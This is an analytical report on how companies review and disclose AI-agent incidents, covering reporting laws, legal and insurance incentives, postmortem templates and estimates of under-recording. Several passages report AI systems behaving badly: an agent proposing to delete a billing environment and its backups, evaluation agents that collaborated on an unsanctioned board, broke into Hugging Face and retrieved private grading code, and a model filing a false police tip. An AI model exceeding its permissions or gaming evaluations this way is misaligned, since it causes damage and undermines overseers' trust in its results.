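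The Kiro team has since described a stronger arrangement for an agent that investigates alarms. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information, and that the team can put controls on the rest. If the same proportion applied to the billing engineer's 41 requests, the engineer would have to decide on only one or two a day. Repair work probably involves more changes than investigation, so the real number would be higher, but it could still be far below 41.

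The ranking is only a default, and the company's own measurements can overturn it. In the fault tree that allowed for stray credentials on 5% of computers, the company could expect about 49 deletions per 1,000 tasks. Removing the delete rights from every role would leave 17. Adding the "weak" sentence to the runbook would leave only about 6:

0.05 × 0.85 × 0.145 ≈ 0.006

For this task, the sentence does more than the hard limit, but the replay tested only one model on one job. The hard limit would also block most deletions of customer databases when the agent follows other runbooks, where the sentence wouldn't help. Doing both leaves about 2 per 1,000, and the sentence takes a minute to write, so the company has no reason to choose between them.

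Before closing the review, the company should test the fixes in a safe copy of the system. Someone can give the agent its new identity, order it to delete the environment and see whether the command fails. They can then delete the copy and time how long it takes to restore it from the separate backups.

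## Deciding what to disclose outside the organisation

The reviewers wrote their finding on the billing outage for colleagues who can change the access rights and move the backups. Customers will want an explanation too. The agent's vendor would benefit from knowing what its product did, and so would other companies, some of which probably run the same agent with similar access. Before deciding how much to tell each of them, the company should check what the law requires.

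### Reporting laws in December 2026

| Rule | Who it covers | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | Applies on paper, but probably to nobody yet |
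| EU general-purpose AI code | Developers of the most capable general models, if they signed | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Applies |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the largest AI models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Applies |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | The same | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
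| White House accord | Six companies | None; the companies agreed to hire outside auditors | 31 December 2026 | Voluntary |

Article 73 has no clear group of providers to bind until the rules that define high-risk systems take effect. Its start date is 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, and the Digital Omnibus, an amending law published in July, left that date unchanged. But the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives their new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even after those dates, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk requirements will cover a system already on the market only if somebody substantially modifies it.

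The Omnibus didn't delay the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review. Developers can sign a code of practice to show how they meet those duties, and the code is the only rule in the table that requires a root cause analysis by name. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires a description of the model outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including inputs and any failed safeguards. The developer sends a first report by the deadline in the table, updates it at least every four weeks, and delivers the full analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident.

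Ezell and colleagues complained in 2025 that a draft of the code didn't explain how to carry out such an analysis. The final version lists what the analysis should include but still gives no method. If the billing agent's vendor had to write an analysis, it could describe the proposal to recreate the environment and perhaps the runbook the agent had read. The vendor couldn't explain why the engineer's role included delete rights, because only the customer knows that.

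California requires much less. Under the statute, which CounselStack reproduces, the reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The form needn't include a cause. The public can't obtain the reports through the state's public records law, though from 2027 the state must produce an anonymised summary each year.

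New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) states that the disaster reports the law requires from these companies will be exempt from public records requests. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes the unit that the attorney general has already set up to enforce the law.

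Companies signed the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments, in September. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX as the companies that agreed to hire auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. An outside auditor could find incidents that a company would rather not mention, but this helps other companies only if somebody shares the findings with them.

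### Why an ordinary outage falls below every threshold

The billing company doesn't develop frontier models, so neither state law covers it. Its vendor might be covered, but the outage still wouldn't qualify as a critical safety incident. Sidhu and colleagues report that New York adopted California's definition of the term. The definition requires death, bodily injury or harm from a "catastrophic risk", except in cases of certain kinds of deception by a model. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If the billing outage cost $300,000, as in the earlier example, that is 0.03% of the damage threshold.

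The EU's threshold is lower, but the billing outage still falls well short of it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists temporary downtime as an example of an incident, but only a "serious incident" must be reported. Losing financial records can count as irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure if nobody can reliably restore them. Billing was running again after five hours, and few companies' billing systems are critical infrastructure. The Kiro, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS incidents would probably fall short too, since none involved reported injuries and the lost data in the last two cases was recovered.

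Human approval doesn't by itself take an incident outside the EU rules. Under the Commission's draft, AI can cause harm indirectly, as when a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis because an AI system misread a scan. But the next paragraph excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". A provider could therefore cite a finding of human error as a reason not to report.

That argument would be weak in the billing example, because Anthropic's experiment with planted commands gives a provider good reason to expect some bad approvals. The Commission could settle the matter by stating that predictable inattention is not an unexpected error. A similar argument is possible under California's law, because Mayer Brown (2025) lists an exclusion for harm that a model caused in combination with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute" to it. Under either law, the cause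 assigned to an incident can affect whether anyone has to report it.

Older laws may still apply. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity rules for essential services, requires notice of incidents that could severely disrupt a service, whether or not AI was involved. Data-protection law may require a report if customers' personal data was lost. The company should ask a lawyer about both on the first day, because the deadlines can be short.

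### Lawsuits and legal privilege

If no law requires disclosure, the company can choose, and its lawyers will probably advise it to say little. A customer suing over the outage could quote the finding that the agent had a permission it didn't need. The replay is even more awkward, because once the company knows that the agent proposed deletion in 24 of 60 runs, it can't easily call a second deletion unforeseeable. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that nobody run the replay.

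Using AI to write the review can create further evidence. RadarFirst's *Special Considerations Causality and Severity* (2026), a paper from an incident-response software vendor, warns that prompts, outputs and tool logs may have to be handed over in a US lawsuit. Courts have ordered companies to produce such material in some cases and protected prompts written by lawyers in others. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the European Commission's assurance that reporting an incident to a regulator is not an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts that this will necessarily hold in practice.

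Companies often respond by having a lawyer run the investigation. Legal privilege keeps confidential communications between lawyers and clients out of court, and a related US rule protects documents prepared for litigation. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines how this affects reviews of cyberattacks, based on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, insurers, investigators and others. Lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited the investigators' direct contact with the client, and restricted who at the company could read the conclusions. They also frequently refused to give insurers and regulators anything in writing.

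The resulting review is safer in court, but the engineers who need to prevent the next attack may never see it. This evidence comes from interviews about cyberattacks, so it can't show how often the same thing happens after an AI agent causes an outage. The incentive is much the same, though, and a review of an action that an engineer approved could lose more useful material. A lawyer could object to all of its most useful parts, which are an account of what the engineer saw, a replay and a list of fixes.

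Legal privilege is reasonable to defend because some companies would investigate less, or write less down, if they expected an opponent to read every page. But a company can protect legal advice without hiding the facts from its own staff. The engineers can write an ordinary postmortem about what happened and what to change, while the lawyers write a separate, privileged memo about who might be liable. The postmortem might still end up in court, so the engineers should avoid legal terms such as "negligent" and make only claims they can support.

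### Insurance, contracts and sales

Insurance can give a company a reason to describe the same outage differently. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) explains that most of the risk from AI agents currently falls under "silent coverage", existing policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Insurers are starting to write exclusions. If the billing company's policy covers employees' mistakes but excludes losses caused by AI, the company could recover $300,000 more by reporting that "an engineer approved a deletion" than by reporting that "an AI agent proposed a deletion".

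Both descriptions are true, and whether the exclusion applies would depend on its exact wording. The company should give its insurer the full finding, because leaving out the agent could lead the insurer to reject the claim and perhaps cancel the policy. Insurers could also encourage better records by requiring a structured technical report before paying a major claim, as Trout and colleagues suggest. The lead author works for a company that insures AI agents, so he has an interest in a larger market, but the proposal would make it harder for policyholders to leave an agent out of a claim.

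Vendor contracts also affect what the vendor and the customer each want the finding to emphasise. Vendors' terms commonly make customers responsible for checking what the AI produces. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have long required users to evaluate output before relying on it, with human review where appropriate. Under such terms, a finding that the engineer approved without checking may be close to an admission that the customer broke the contract. The customer therefore has a reason to stress the agent's choice, and the vendor to stress the approval. Neither has much reason to publish the log, because it might help the other.

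Whatever the contract says about checking, reviewers should still record what the prompt displayed, since a one-line summary left the engineer little to check.

A company that sells the tool that failed, as Amazon does with Kiro, has the strongest reason to leave the tool out of its account of the incident. It also knows the most, since it can examine the model, the scaffolding and the customer's side of the incident. It might well reach the right answer, but outsiders can't tell unless it publishes evidence or allows an independent review.

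### A model of the decision

Suppose that publishing a full account of an incident would cost a company $2 million in lawsuits, lost customers and staff time. If it stays silent, there is a 10% chance that the story comes out anyway and costs it $8 million, because it would look as if it had something to hide. Other companies would save $5 million by learning from the account.

expected cost of silence = 0.10 × $8 million = $0.8 million

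Disclosure costs the company $2 million and silence is expected to cost it $0.8 million, so a company that considers only its own costs stays silent and saves $1.2 million. But disclosure would have saved others $5 million, making it better by $3.8 million when everyone's costs are counted.

The company would disclose if legal protection cut the cost of disclosure to $0.5 million. Without protection, it would disclose only if the chance of discovery rose above 25% or the loss on discovery rose above $20 million. Those changes look harder to achieve, because finding hidden incidents takes investigators or whistleblowers, and very large penalties may encourage companies to hide incidents more carefully.

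Real companies can also announce the outage without mentioning the AI. Suppose a notice blaming "operator error" costs $0.3 million and lowers the chance of the full story emerging to 5%, because most people stop asking.

| Choice | Cost now | Expected later cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | $0 | 10% of $8 million | $0.8 million |
| Announce an operator error | $0.3 million | 5% of $8 million | $0.7 million |
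| Publish the full account | $2 million | None | $2 million |
| Publish the full account, with protection | $0.5 million | None | $0.5 million |

The misleading notice, which blames the operator, is now the cheapest choice unless the company has protection. Partial protection could leave it the cheapest. If protection cut the cost of the full account to $0.75 million, that account would cost less than silence but more than the misleading notice. A lawmaker who measured success by the number of incidents announced might think the policy had worked, because a misleading notice still counts as an announcement.

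These figures are invented, and managers don't decide by money alone. Some would publish because they think customers deserve to know. The people estimating the chance of discovery may be the ones who would be embarrassed by it, and they could easily underestimate the chance.

Existing laws offer some protection, but only for incidents serious enough to report. California and New York keep reports out of public records, and IRMI notes that private parties can't sue under the RAISE Act, though the Act doesn't stop them from suing over the harm itself. The billing company would get none of this protection for a voluntary account of its outage. But if a confidential report never reaches other companies, they can't save the $5 million, and an anonymised yearly summary may be too vague to help an engineer setting an agent's permissions. Confidential reporting systems in other industries try to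 solve this by publishing the lessons without the names.

### What happened when AI labs disclosed incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the following month. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored rather than stealing the answers.

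An outside investigation was especially valuable here because OpenAI sells the models and would have struggled to persuade critics that its own count was complete. OpenAI has also disclosed an incident that outsiders could hardly have discovered. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), the company says that on 19 July five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on its research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

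On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The allegation concerns those safeguards, not OpenAI's decision to disclose the attack. OpenAI also couldn't have counted on keeping the break-in secret, because the victim was another company. Still, a published count of attacking agents is useful to anyone building a legal case, as other companies' lawyers have probably noticed.

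In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026; The Business Times, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, 2026). *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October, describes this and other unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

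Part of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip, and a shorter reporting deadline wouldn't have reduced that part. California's 15-day deadline, for example, starts when the developer discovers an incident. A company that wants to avoid this criticism needs to monitor its agents and be willing to report what they do.

In both cases, the public complaints were about the harm or the delay, not the decision to disclose. Benefits to the companies from disclosing are harder to find. Anthropic's accounts of its evaluation incidents gave other organisations a worked example of replay, but those organisations get most of the benefit, much as in the model. Two large AI companies are also a poor guide to what would happen to a billing company, because journalists and regulators watch them and they need public trust to sell increasingly powerful models. A smaller company that disclosed an incident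 would probably get less attention of any kind, including criticism.

### Whom to tell about the billing outage

| Audience | Duty to tell them | What to say | When | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Depends on their contracts | How long billing was down, what happened to their data, what the agent and the engineer each did, and what has changed | Outage notice the same day; causes after the review | The engineer's name; other customers' data |
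| Vendor | Usually none, unless the contract includes one | The session identifier, model version, request, command, prompt display and replay results | Request to preserve logs the same day; results when ready | Interview notes; customers' personal data |
| Regulator | None under the AI laws above; data-protection or industry rules may apply | The facts the rule asks for, marked as provisional if necessary | By the legal deadline | Guesses about fault |
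| Public | None | A short version of the finding, including the replay rates | After removing the delete rights and moving the backups | Names, credentials and anything that would help an attacker |

The notice to customers about the cause could be short:

> Billing was unavailable for five hours. An AI agent proposed rebuilding the billing system to clear a stuck job, and one of our engineers approved it. The rebuild deleted the system and its backups. The agent had access it did not need, and the approval request did not show what would be deleted. We have removed that access and moved the backups.

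The company should publish this version only once the last sentence is true. If the public account names the vendor's product, the vendor should have a chance to correct factual errors before publication, but not to approve the conclusions. Naming the model would help other customers test their own set-ups. If the account names it, it should also include the replay with the corrected runbook, because "this model proposed deletion in 40% of runs" would be misleading without the 5% figure from that replay.

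If it considered only money, the company might still prefer to leave the agent out of its notice. But its customers already know that billing went down, so it has to tell them something, and several employees know what happened. If the notice mentioned only the engineer, those employees would also learn that the company's promise not to blame people doesn't cover what it tells customers.

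## Why incident records leave out the AI's part

A company can leave its AI agent out of a public notice and still keep an accurate record for its own engineers. But mention of the AI can also disappear from the internal record, as may have happened at Amazon in March 2026.

### Amazon's retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. On 2 March, shoppers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout. On 5 March, a six-hour outage kept shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* repeats reports that Amazon lost about 120,000 orders in the first outage and about 6.3 million in the second. At the time, Amazon attributed the 5 March outage to "a software code deployment".

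Amazon's retail engineers discussed the outages at their weekly operations meeting on 10 March. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays the Financial Times' account of a briefing note for the meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" (widespread damage from each) and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues* adds that the note mentioned generative AI tools whose safeguards were "not yet fully established".

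Someone then removed the reference to AI from the note. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the Financial Times saw both versions and that the deletion came before the meeting. According to Nolan, CNBC also saw the original wording and reported the deletion.

Amazon replied in a public post, which makes these claims:

- Only one of the incidents involved AI tools. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.
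- The cause of that incident was "unrelated to AI". Amazon's systems had let a "user error" do more damage than it should have.
- None of the incidents involved AI-written code, and they were unrelated to each other.
- They affected only the retail store, not AWS, Amazon's cloud business.
- Amazon did not introduce new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.
- The meeting was routine, and Amazon has since updated its internal guidance.
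- The Financial Times corrected some of its first claims, but other outlets went on repeating them.

Given these corrections, the outages are not proof that AI-written code broke Amazon's store. The dispute over approvals may be partly a misunderstanding. Canadian Occupational Safety describes a 90-day "reset" with extra approvals for changes to about 335 critical systems. If those approvals apply whether or not an engineer used AI, Amazon can truthfully deny having an AI-specific rule.

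Even the wording of Amazon's explanation varies. Roytburg quotes the company as blaming advice that "an agent" inferred, while the post on Amazon's website refers to "an AI tool". The difference matters because the tool may only have answered a question.

"Unrelated to AI" is hard to reconcile with the rest of Amazon's explanation. An AI tool gave an engineer bad advice, the engineer followed it, and something broke. The advice was a contributing factor unless the engineer would probably have made the same mistake without it. That is possible, because the old wiki might have misled a person too. But Amazon says the tool inferred the advice, so the wiki may not have stated it directly. Giving the same wiki page to a few engineers would help show whether they would make the same mistake.

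As with Kiro, the lack of limits on the damage one engineer's mistake could do is still a reasonable root cause, but the record should also include the advice.

The deletion could also have been innocent. If only one incident involved AI, it was wrong to suggest a trend, and a careful editor would have changed the note. An accurate replacement would still have mentioned that incident, but the published reporting doesn't establish whether the final note did so elsewhere.

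Quinn (*2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, 2026) finds Amazon's reaction more worrying than the outages. Amazon published two rebuttals in three weeks, the first about Kiro, and Quinn can't recall AWS publishing one over a routine outage. Quinn concludes that Amazon fears the idea that AI causes incidents. This is plausible, but routine outages also produce fewer newspaper stories to rebut.

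### Forms with no field for what the AI inferred

An incident record can omit the AI's part even when its author has nothing to hide. tianpan.co's *The Postmortem Template With No Row for the Model's Inference* describes an agent that misdiagnosed a stuck queue and ran the recovery script for a different problem. The postmortem's author stared at the "Root Cause" field for a while, then wrote that the runbook was incorrect, although it was fine. The team planned to tighten the runbook's wording and add a confirmation prompt to the script.

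The blog calls both fixes useless. That slightly understates the prompt's value, since an engineer might have noticed that the script was the wrong one. But neither fix would have helped the agent diagnose the next stuck queue.

According to the blog, most postmortem templates are based on Google's and prompt writers to look for a specific thing to fix, such as code, a setting or a document. An agent's mistaken inference doesn't fit that description, so writers record the nearest thing that does. The blog proposes four extra fields, which reviewers could fill in for the billing example as follows.

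| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| What the agent inferred | Recreating the environment was a suitable way to clear the job |
| What it should have inferred | Recreating the environment would also destroy the backups |
| What information it missed | The location of the backups |
| What would have changed the inference | A sentence in the runbook, which cut deletion proposals from 40% to 5% in replays |

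The billing runbook was incomplete, unlike the one in the blog. An ordinary form would record the same root cause for both incidents, "runbook incorrect", and only a test such as a replay could distinguish them.

A form can also leave out what an AI got right. The blog cites a March 2026 outage at a company called Firetiger, whose agent identified the problem but lacked the tools to undo the faulty change. The lesson was to give the agent more access, the opposite of the lesson from the billing example.

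This evidence comes from one engineer's blog, which has no data on how common the problem is, but any company can quickly check its own template for it. Adding fields may not be enough, because people in a hurry skip them. A required question would be harder to ignore, such as "Did an AI tool advise, propose or act?" with the answers yes, no and unknown. Without "unknown", people who never checked would probably answer "no".

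### People who don't mention the AI

Many workers hide their use of AI even when nothing has gone wrong. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and KPMG. Among employees who used AI at work, 57% said they had hidden it and presented the output as their own, and 56% said they had made mistakes because of AI. In Microsoft and LinkedIn's *2024 Work Trend Index*, 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks.

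Neither survey asked about incidents. Hiding AI use in a sales presentation is easier than hiding it from reviewers with access to logs, and some of the stigma may have faded now that companies such as Amazon set targets for AI use. On the other hand, someone who has just caused an outage has more to lose by admitting they used AI. The surveys are good evidence that people often don't disclose AI use, but their percentages aren't reliable estimates of how often incident reports omit it.

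AI advice is easier to hide than AI action. If an engineer asks a chatbot for help on a personal phone and then types the command it suggests, the audit log correctly names the engineer, and no company system records the advice. Giving agents their own identities wouldn't reveal the advice, because no agent touched the system.

People can also forget that an AI was involved. An engineer may accept AI-written code in March that fails in May, by which time nobody remembers who or what wrote it. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, told Nolan that companies can easily measure how much more code they produce with AI, but not what that code later causes. Loker also described AI-written code that looked valid but would have taken down the company's live database. Someone caught it before release, so many companies would never have recorded it as an incident.

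### Reviews that stop at the last human decision

Road safety has a famous example of people treating the last human action as the cause. *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (Singh, 2015) assigned the "critical reason" to the driver in 94% of crashes. Singh defined the critical reason as the immediate reason for the event that led to the crash, often the last failure in a chain, and warned against reading it as the cause or as an assignment of fault. People have still often cited the figure as proof that human error causes 94% of crashes. The 94% can include a driver who skidded on a badly drained bend, but the figure doesn't record the poor drainage.

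Approval prompts make this problem worse because a person always makes the final decision. A company that recorded only that decision would count every incident involving an approved action as human error, however bad the agent's proposal was. Amazon's "user error" label similarly refers to the engineer's decision to follow the advice, which was the last decision anyone made before the damage.

### Databases built from news reports

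Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on the press, so an incident usually appears in one only if a journalist hears about it and an account of it mentions AI. Amazon's retail outages qualified because people leaked internal documents to two large news organisations. Few reporters look for leaked documents about smaller failures, such as a company's billing system going down for an afternoon.

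Database entries can also repeat mistakes in the first news stories. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes outages in both the store and AWS to AI-assisted code. Amazon denies both claims, but the summary doesn't mention this. The number of entries in such a database is therefore a poor estimate of how many AI incidents occur, and a sudden rise may reflect a week of heavy press coverage.

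### Older records of machines in incidents

Medical devices have a much longer reporting history than AI agents. Manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions. *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports* (Handley, Krevat and colleagues, 2024) examined 429 reports about devices that use AI or machine learning.

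| Did AI contribute? | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly | 108 | 25.2% |
| Too little information to tell | 148 | 34.5% |
| Apparently not | 173 | 40.3% |

AI may have played a part in anywhere from 25% to 60% of the events, depending on what happened in the 148 unclear cases. Handley and colleagues already knew that all of these devices contained AI, yet a third of the reports still lacked enough information to tell whether it played a part. A reader of ordinary software postmortems usually has to work out whether the system used AI at all.

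*A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the FDA's system suits hardware failures better than AI failures. A model can slowly become less accurate because its patients differ from those in its training data. This may never trigger a report because nothing visibly fails, whereas a scanner that stops working is plainly a malfunction.

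Software companies have a voluntary equivalent in the VOID, a public collection of incident reports. *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (2024), a VOID study of 189 reports, covers automation in general, most of it much simpler than an AI agent. Automation could help cause an incident, detect it, or help or hinder the repair, and people had to step in to resolve about three-quarters of the incidents. A single "AI involved" box therefore wouldn't distinguish an agent that deleted a database from one that helped restore it. Any automation that companies left out of their reports is also missing from the study, which makes under-recording hard to measure from published postmortems.

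### The 30-second rule

US crash reporting does a better job of recording the AI's part. In 2021, NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, issued an order that requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Driver assistance here means a system that controls both steering and speed while the driver stays fully engaged. A crash can qualify if the system was on at impact or at any time in the 30 seconds before.

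NHTSA has amended the order three times, most recently in 2025. The latest amendment reduced the reporting burden but kept the 30-second window, according to a supporting statement reproduced on OMB.report. A 2026 NHTSA notice has the same wording.

The window matters because these systems can switch off just before a crash. In 2022, NHTSA analysed 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit stationary emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact. If a form had asked who was in control at the moment of the crash, "the driver" would often have been accurate but of little use, because it would have left out that Autopilot was in control until just before.

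Answering "Who was in control?" also requires a judgement about what people dispute after a crash, and the company answering usually has an interest in the answer. A log can show whether the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. A manufacturer can report that without accepting that its system did anything wrong, and investigators can look for the cause later.

For each incident, a software company could ask whether an AI tool advised on, proposed or made a change to the affected system in the previous 24 hours. The billing outage would count, because the agent made its proposal less than a minute before the failure. An incident like the one Amazon describes would also count if the engineer acted within a day of getting the advice, even though the tool controlled nothing. The 24-hour window would miss code that fails weeks after its release, so the company could also label AI-assisted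 changes when engineers submit them and count every incident later traced to one, however old the change is.

The main weakness of a time window is that it also counts coincidences. Suppose agents work on a system during 70% of all 24-hour periods. About 70 of every 100 incidents would then fall within the window even if the agents never caused any. If the actual number were 80, the agents might have contributed to the extra 10, or they might be busier on days when engineers make many changes, which can also cause incidents. The record therefore needs a second field where reviewers can note, after investigating, whether the AI contributed.

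The crash data have another weakness that AI incident records would share. Companies have to report only the crashes they receive notice of, so a manufacturer whose cars transmit data automatically will probably report more crashes than a manufacturer that waits for complaints. Similarly, a software company with good logs could appear to have more AI incidents than a competitor that logs carelessly.

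### When AI gets too much blame

Some accounts blame AI too much, perhaps because an AI breaking a famous website makes a better story than an outdated wiki. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) reports that Kiro took down AWS for 13 hours, but the outage affected only one cost-tracking service in one region. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, a university commentary on the retail outages, states as fact that Amazon introduced senior reviews for AI-assisted changes, which Amazon denies.

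People can also use AI as an excuse. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them said he hadn't known that it could make up cases. The judge accepted that lawyers may use AI tools, but fined them $5,000, partly because they had stood by the fake decisions after others questioned them. ChatGPT did contribute to the incident, but a record that covered only its part would have left out the lawyers' worst conduct.

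A promise not to penalise AI use could encourage people to blame AI falsely. An engineer who deleted a system by hand might find it safer to say that an agent had suggested the deletion. Reviewers should therefore check the activity log whether someone claims that AI was involved or that it wasn't.

A more basic objection to counting AI incidents is that if AI does most of a company's work, it will be involved in most of the company's incidents, even if it makes fewer mistakes than people do. The analyst Holger Mueller told Tech Brew that "the bar for AI code is the human error rate". This is a good reason to record how much work the AI did as well as which incidents involved it, because nobody can compare the two error rates without both.

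The evidence that AI is blamed too often comes mostly from a few famous cases, where journalists had a reason to look for AI. Records are more likely to leave out the AI's part in the dull incidents that only a company's own staff hear about, which are far more common. Under-recording is therefore probably the larger problem inside companies, but a company can check this for itself.

### Estimating how many incidents are missing

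A company that has two separate ways of finding incidents can estimate the total number with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose the billing company reviews a year of incidents. One team audits the logs and finds 40 in which an AI played a part. Another team surveys the people who worked on each incident and finds 30. The survey should record the incident number but not the respondent's name, so that people can answer honestly and the teams can still match the two lists. Twenty incidents appear on both.

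The survey found 20 of the 40 incidents in the log audit, or half. If it also found half of all AI-involved incidents, its 30 must be half of the total:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The two lists contain 50 different incidents, and the method estimates that there were 10 more that neither team found, for a total of 60. If the company's postmortems mention AI in 18 of those, they record the AI's part in 30% of the incidents and leave it out of the other 42.

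Chance affects the overlap, so the company should also calculate a margin of error. A standard formula uses the sizes of both lists, the overlap, and the 20 and 10 incidents found only by the log audit and only by the survey:

standard error ≈ √(41 × 31 × 20 × 10 / (21² × 22)) ≈ 5.1

95% interval ≈ 60 ± 1.96 × 5.1 ≈ 50 to 70

The postmortems therefore record about 26% to 36% of AI-involved incidents, if the method's assumptions hold. The method assumes that both teams cover the same period, match incidents correctly and include only incidents in which an AI played a part. It also assumes that every incident has some chance of being found, and that being on one list does not make an incident more or less likely to be on the other.

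| Problem | Estimated total | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both teams find big outages more easily than small ones | Too low | With a true total of 80, an overlap of 15 would be expected, but big outages raise it to 20 |
| Logs cover approved tools, while staff mostly report unapproved ones | Too high | With a true total of 50, an overlap of 24 would be expected, but only 20 incidents are on both lists |
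| The teams fail to match some incidents | Too high | With 25 real matches, the estimate would be 48 |
| The log audit includes coincidences | Too high | Removing four incidents found only in the logs lowers the estimate to 54 |
| Some AI use leaves no log and nobody admits to it | Too low | An engineer privately asks a chatbot for advice |

An estimated total that is too low makes the postmortems look more complete than they are. If the true total were 80, they would cover only 22.5% of the incidents. If the company matches incidents carefully and excludes coincidences, the estimate of 60 is more likely to be too low than too high, because both teams tend to notice big outages and both can miss secret AI use. Estimating large and small incidents separately would reduce the error from big outages, but not the error from secret AI use.

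The postmortems offer a partial check on the estimate, provided that neither team used them to build its list. The estimate implies that the two teams together missed one incident in six, so about three of the 18 incidents in the postmortems should be missing from both lists. Suppose eight are missing from both lists. The teams then found only 10 of the 18, which suggests that their 50 incidents are 10/18 of a total of about 90. The postmortems would then record about 20% of all incidents.

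## What missing records do to learning across industry

When a postmortem omits the AI, the company usually counts the incident as a human error. Suppose the billing company had 200 incidents in the year it audited and estimated that AI played a part in 60 of them, but the postmortems mention AI in only 18. Suppose also that engineers made 10,000 changes to its systems that year, 2,500 of them with AI assistance, and that each incident followed a different change.

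| | AI-assisted changes | Other changes | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 2,500 | 7,500 | |
| Actual incidents | 60 (2.40%) | 140 (1.87%) | 1.29 |
| Incidents according to the postmortems | 18 (0.72%) | 182 (2.43%) | 0.30 |

AI-assisted changes led to incidents about 1.29 times as often as other changes. A manager who relied on the postmortems would calculate a ratio of 0.30 instead, conclude that AI-assisted changes were much safer, and perhaps tell engineers to use AI for more of their work.

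Misfiling these 42 incidents distorts the ratio more than losing them would, because it lowers one column's count and raises the other's. If the company had lost all 42 instead, the ratio would be 0.39. AI-assisted changes would keep looking safer until the postmortems mentioned AI in at least 50 of the 60 incidents.

The true ratio is uncertain too. The 95% interval for the 60 incidents ran from 50 to 70, which gives ratios from 1.0 to 1.6. The company can be confident that 0.30 is wrong, but not that AI-assisted changes are riskier. Even a ratio of 1.6 wouldn't show that the AI was at fault, since engineers may give agents the hardest jobs.

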